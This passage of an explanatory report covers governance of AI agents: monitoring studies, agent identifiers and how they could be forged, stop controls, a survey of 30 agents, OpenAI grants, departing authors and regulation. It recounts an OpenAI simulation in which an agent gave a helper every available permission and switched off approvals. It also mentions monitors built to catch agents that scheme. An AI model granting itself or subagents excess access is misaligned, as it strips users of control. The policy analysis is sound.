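Much of what a user would want to know about an agent's work involves defensible choices rather than misconduct. An agent might, for example, delete saved data while tidying up when the user would have kept it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors can pick out such choices. They took 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something, removed the objection, and asked eight models which decision the user should check. Even with a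 method that organised the evidence, the models scored between about 0.28 and 0.52 out of 1. The test covers only Python programming, but it suggests that monitors are still poor at picking out the entries in a long ledger that deserve a user's attention.

### Tracing an agent to a person

A deployer's monitoring does little to help someone who receives a call from a stranger's agent. Shavit and colleagues suggested that the prospect of being traced might still deter criminals from using agents for scams. They proposed an agent identifier, similar to a business registration, that records who is using the agent and who else can be held accountable for it.

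They wanted the identifier to be optional in most settings, because making it compulsory would make it easier to spy on people's use of AI. A bank or an online shop could still require one before dealing with an agent. Criminals would have a strong incentive to forge identifiers, and an identifier doesn't help victims who never dealt with the agent directly, such as people attacked with malicious code that a hacker used an agent to write.

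*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in more detail. It proposes attaching an identifier to each instance, roughly one session with one user, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. The identifier would link to information such as safety certificates or past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number links to its maintenance history. If an agent creates other agents, their identifiers could point back to the original agent.

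Their analysis splits the forgery problem into parts:

- An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to the recipient. The encryption that already protects web traffic mostly prevents this.
- An attacker could invent an identifier and attribute it to a reputable company. A digital signature from the real company would expose the fake.
- An attacker could copy a genuine identifier and attach it to a different agent. To prevent this, the identifier must be tied to what the agent actually sends, and existing standards for tracing the origin of digital content offer a way of doing so.

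Even a genuine identifier is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments. For example, a payment service could slow down agents without identifiers but still let them in.

Steven Adler, who co-wrote the white paper, also co-wrote a 2024 paper on personhood credentials, which let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. These credentials don't identify AI systems, but Chan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that a link between an agent and its user could likewise reveal only that a real person is responsible. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it when there is a legal reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

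That would protect more of the user's privacy than a public register, but someone still has to collect the names, and thieves could steal them. Certificates can also mislead. One example in the same paper is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it had certified were less trustworthy than those it hadn't.

Products have adopted only a small part of this. ChatGPT agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the site can check the signature against a public key. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that it was the only one of 30 leading agents to do so at the end of 2025. The signature protects fairly well against forgery because it proves that a request came from ChatGPT agent, but it doesn't show which user sent the agent. A victim would still need OpenAI's help to find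 that person.

Six of the 30 agents instead present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because Perplexity's Comet agent did not identify itself, and has since sued. Identifiers are useful only if websites recognise them, and developers have little reason to add one voluntarily to an agent that a site might block.

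### Stopping an agent without leaving a mess

Shavit and colleagues regarded interruptibility, the crudest of the seven practices, as a critical backstop. They said a user should always be able to stop an agent entirely, or to withdraw one permission, such as access to a bank account, while the rest of its work continues.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and the user stops it after two invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that the others haven't heard of. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells anyone already invited that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen, because the agent can't do this once it has been stopped. The same script helps if the agent crashes.

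This gets harder as tasks get longer. An agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system may have no simple way back, and the fallback might need the skills of another agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes rollbacks, which undo or void what an agent has done. Chan and colleagues observe that rollbacks, unlike identifiers, are useful even if few others adopt them.

An agent may also start other agents, which could continue the task after the user stops the first one. The white paper therefore says the original user should be able to shut down all of them. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. OpenAI reports that Astra gave the helper every available permission across its connected accounts, switched off approval for individual actions and scheduled it to run. A user who didn't read the settings would have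 had a recurring agent with far more power than the job needed.

Some users, such as scammers, won't want to stop their agents, so Shavit and colleagues wanted the deployer and the data centre operator to be able to stop them too. They thought that either might share responsibility for serious continuing harm that it could have halted. Shutdown could be automatic, like the circuit breakers that pause trading when a stock market falls sharply. To use this power well, a data centre operator would need to know roughly which agents it is running, and they worried about privacy and about operators using shutdowns to police harmless activity. They also saw cases where stopping an agent is the wrong choice, such as when a faulty agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

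The best evidence on stop controls comes from product documentation, and it is mixed. Most prominent agents can be paused or stopped in some way, but some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues also found that users of the browser agents Comet and Browser Use can't easily step in once a task has begun. Their survey records whether a stop control exists, but only testing could show whether stopping an agent that had invited two guests to a meeting would leave them waiting.

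### What developers disclose about 30 agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, is the broadest check on how far these practices have spread. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were publicly available, fairly autonomous, useful for general tasks, and either popular or made by a major company. Twelve were chat products, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information up to 31 December 2025. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

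| Finding in the Index | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information found on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without a detailed record | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
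| Published identifying details that websites can verify | 7 |
| Documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| No documented way to stop, despite acting autonomously | 4 |

These figures count what companies disclose. The researchers did not test the agents, so a company with good safeguards but poor documentation looks bad, and a disclosed stop button counts even if it doesn't work. The Index also predates the monitoring that OpenAI introduced with Astra. Even so, a customer or court trying to establish whether a deployer took reasonable care would often have only these public documents to start from.

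The gaps are widest among the business platforms, where information was missing for 66% of the safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products. Several of these platforms leave safeguards to the customer. HubSpot, for example, requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will build, while customers can't inspect the OpenAI models their agents run on.

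## The grants, the departures and who carried the work on

The white paper left most of its practical questions open, and OpenAI offered to pay outside researchers to work on them. Little is publicly known about what came of the offer. At least six of the sixteen authors have since left OpenAI, and other organisations have taken up parts of the agenda.

### A small grant program and a much larger one

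OpenAI offered between $10,000 and $100,000 per project, for work lasting three to eight months, and could add API credits or ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. Anyone could apply, though OpenAI particularly welcomed academics, nonprofits and independent researchers and would not fund commercial products. Applications were open from 14 December 2023 to 20 January 2024. OpenAI planned to notify the winners on 9 February, pending compliance checks.

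OpenAI listed the seven practices as areas of interest and posed questions about each. For example, it asked which actions should require approval and how to give users enough context before they agree. It also asked which failures to monitor for and when a human still needs to watch. Researchers could also study indirect effects, such as job losses, adoption races and over-reliance on agents where a lot is at stake.

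OpenAI preferred research that could soon influence how people build agents, for example within 12 months. This suited some of the questions much better than others. Eight months is enough to build a prototype identifier or test how users respond to approval requests, but not to find out whether agents displace workers, especially when hardly any workplaces were using agents yet.

At the same time, the company opened a much larger program on a more distant problem, keeping superhuman AI systems safe. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the company and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put up $10 million for technical research. Those grants ran from $100,000 to $2 million, so the smallest was as big as the largest grant for research on agents. OpenAI never announced a total for the agent program. UMBC's *OpenAI research grants* (2023), a notice to staff at the University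 of Maryland, Baltimore County, advertised the two calls together and gave the larger program a deadline four weeks after the agent program's.

The two programs overlapped. Both invited work on whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer, and researchers could request up to twenty times as much money from the larger one. OpenAI may therefore have funded work on some of the white paper's questions through the larger program.

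### What can be traced to the grants

Nothing can be traced to the agent grants so far. OpenAI has not published a list of recipients, a total or a final report, and no known paper credits the program. At least one researcher publicly looked for partners on an application. He proposed SociaLLM, a language model that would make an agent's behaviour easier to read and help detect deception by comparing how the agent comes across to different people. There is no sign that he received a grant.

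The best financial evidence is the 2024 tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. It lists 22 grants, which add up to the full $7,610,333 that the nonprofit gave away that year, so no small grants are missing. Fourteen of them, worth about $4.9 million in total, are labeled "Superalignment Research Grant". Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley received the most, at $950,000 each. No grant's label mentions agents.

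Four of the 22 grants are between $10,000 and $100,000, but their labels suggest other purposes: an economic opportunity prize, AI for small farms, Khan Academy's tutoring software and a Foundation Day grant. The nonprofit also reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organisations.

If OpenAI paid for research on agents in 2024, the money therefore probably came from its for-profit business, whose grants this return doesn't cover. OpenAI might also have paid in another year, given only credits, or awarded nothing. The return is incomplete even for the larger program, since it accounts for only about half of the promised $10 million.

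This leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the program worked. They can't tell whether grants of this size were enough, whether anyone found one of the seven practices unworkable, or whether OpenAI or the researchers withheld results. To spot conflicts of interest, readers of a study of OpenAI's agents must rely on its authors to disclose any money they received from the company.

The research on agent identifiers that appeared in 2024 matches one of the program's areas of interest, but that doesn't show that the program funded it. Researchers can cite a white paper and work on its questions without being paid by OpenAI. If the projects had started in February 2024, even the longest would have ended that October, so researchers have had plenty of time to acknowledge the program's funding in a paper.

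OpenAI has since shown that it can report on small grants. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names the 14 organisations that won its policy grants in August 2026 and summarises each project. The winners share $1 million, or about $71,000 each on average, plus up to $1 million in API credits. More than 400 people and organisations responded to the call. The projects last six months, and results are due in 2027. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that the recipients include American think tanks from across the political spectrum.

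Most of these projects concern economic policy. The Tax Foundation, for example, will study how AI might shift public revenue between wages, profits and other sources. The project closest to the white paper is probably one by the Institute for Security and Technology, which plans to define warning signs that a self-improving AI system is out of control and match them to responses by companies and governments. None of the 14 summaries includes a plan to work out how developers, deployers and users should share responsibility for an agent's mistakes.

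OpenAI's other recent funding is larger and also mostly about something else:

- OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 entries.
- OpenAI gives universities funding and API access through a research consortium called NextGenAI.
- The company contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million available to the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. The project chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications.
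- OpenAI's nonprofit awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits for work such as AI literacy and workforce training, as described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

Some of the alignment research may well help with agents. But OpenAI has not repeated the 2023 call, even though it now sells agents.

### The authors who left

The Superalignment team, which was behind the larger grants and led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was the first to be disbanded. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 and folded its work into other research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024). The deadline for the Superalignment grants had passed three months earlier.

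Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues came from several parts of the company and didn't leave as a group. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy research, left in April 2024 and went on to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. He kept working on agents, and in a 2025 law review article, *Law-Following AI*, he and his co-authors argued that developers should design agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. Their proposal would add duties for the agent itself, though without making it a legal person, whereas the white paper had placed duties only on people and companies.

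Miles Brundage, one of the white paper's three lead authors, announced on 23 October 2024 that he would leave OpenAI that Friday after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted to continue his work with fewer constraints, and Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* adds that he hoped for more freedom to publish in the nonprofit sector. He had been senior adviser for AGI Readiness, a team that studied how OpenAI and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. In comments reported by Futurism, Brundage said OpenAI closed the team and moved its members to other groups.

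Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the world was ready for such systems. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, though headlines made it sound like an accusation. He wrote that whether OpenAI and the world were on track to be ready in time was a different question. OpenAI said it supported his decision to leave and expected independent research to give him a wider influence. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

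Rosie Campbell left about a month after Brundage. In her farewell message, she listed the governance of agentic systems among the subjects she had worked on in almost three and a half years at OpenAI, and said she was glad the company had supported such "neglected, slightly weird" policy research. After Brundage's departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team, she no longer saw a place for herself there to continue it. She later joined Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could deserve moral concern.

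Steven Adler also left in November 2024, after four years, and announced it in January 2025. He said that the pace of AI development frightened him and that companies racing towards AGI were taking a very risky gamble. He has since written about AI safety independently. Andrea Vallone, whose team had studied how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, left at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic.

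David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports ("OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...", October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's general criticism of the culture doesn't show that any particular safety report was wrong.

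These six people had different jobs and gave different reasons for leaving, and Vallone's move may have had nothing to do with agents. Their departures are also weak evidence about the other ten authors. Shavit was still presenting the paper in a talk posted in April 2024.

Campbell's message is good evidence that at least one author could no longer do this kind of policy research at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that the company gave up on the seven practices. OpenAI wrote its rules on an agreed scope for long tasks about a year after she left, and in 2026 it extended monitoring to all internal tool use by its models. The work on what every developer, including OpenAI, should owe the public seems to have shrunk. A company's rules for its own products don't settle that question, and the company can change them at any time.

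### Research money and shared software

The clearest successor to the grant program came from the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund's call for proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), opened on 16 December and offered up to $500,000 per project, five times OpenAI's maximum a year earlier. The call lists the white paper as relevant reading for research on verifying agents' identities.

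The fund invited work on cryptographic methods for giving an agent a lasting identity and detecting tampering. It also invited work on tracking who in an organisation had authorised changes to an agent, which could help establish who was responsible for any harm. It funded tools and tests but did not assign duties to developers, deployers or users.

In 2025 the fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals submitted to this call and others on biological and computer security. The projects received more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Several concern agents, including Apollo Research's work on monitors to detect scheming by agents and a University of Toronto study of how groups of agents might regulate each other through sanctions. No project title mentions identity verification, the subject for which the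 fund had recommended the white paper, although a title may not describe everything a project does.

OpenAI's nonprofit gave the fund $1 million in 2024, some of which may have gone to research on agents. In its original call for proposals, the fund described itself as independent of its funders and said that criticism of them would not count against a proposal. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. When Meridian began winding down in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum took over. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum, so the fund's independence from the companies its grantees study is now less certain.

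OpenAI also started a Safety Fellowship in 2026. A fellowship pays researchers, so it doesn't assign duties to the parties either.

A different kind of effort began on 9 December 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software. OpenAI (2025) describes its purpose as making agents and tools from different companies work together. The three founders each contributed a project:

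- OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a simple text file in which programmers leave instructions for coding agents, such as which tests to run.
- Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data.
- Block gave goose, an open-source agent.

AGENTS.md is related to the white paper's advice on default behaviour because it lets people settle details that an agent would otherwise have to guess. More than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it by the time the foundation opened. OpenAI argues that open standards also make agents safer. This is plausible because a shared format makes an agent's behaviour easier to predict, but an agent can still ignore instructions written in that format. The founding announcement doesn't make anyone responsible for addressing this.

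### Guidance and law from governments

Singapore has come closest to the baseline that Shavit and colleagues wanted. On 22 January 2026 it released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help end users to act responsibly. It overlaps with much of the seven practices and assigns responsibilities to the various parties, but it is voluntary. A court could still treat it as evidence of what a careful company does, and Shavit and colleagues expected a baseline to gain force in this way before any law existed.

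Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, thought it was the only formal framework specifically for agentic AI. Their systematic search covered academic papers but not government documents, so this finding is less secure than the rest of their review. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and identity. Those technical standards are also voluntary. They could help a victim trace an agent, but they don't determine who has to pay.

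The European Union does have binding rules that divide duties among several parties. Its AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024, but lawmakers wrote it before agents were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, or systems intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that shops for cake ingredients would probably not qualify. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

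The Act's terms are easy to confuse with the white paper's. A model provider under the Act is roughly a model developer in the paper. The company that builds an agent and puts it on the market is usually a system provider under the Act but a system deployer in the paper. A deployer under the Act is an organisation or professional that uses the system at work, and would usually be a user in the paper. A person who uses an agent for private shopping isn't a deployer under the Act, so has none of a deployer's duties.

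Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents strain this division of duties because each party depends on information that another holds. A system provider may not know enough about the underlying model to foresee what its agent will do, and the model provider may not know what tools the agent will have. The Act relies on providers to share this information, but that doesn't help much if no single company understands the whole system.

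They also criticise the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. One of their examples is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave generous discounts to employees who asked. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, problems that an assessment in Anthropic's offices would have missed.

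The United States has no comparable law, though members of Congress have made several proposals. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). This would make a specific party responsible, as the white paper called for, but it might not help the user in the cheesecake story, who isn't a third party.
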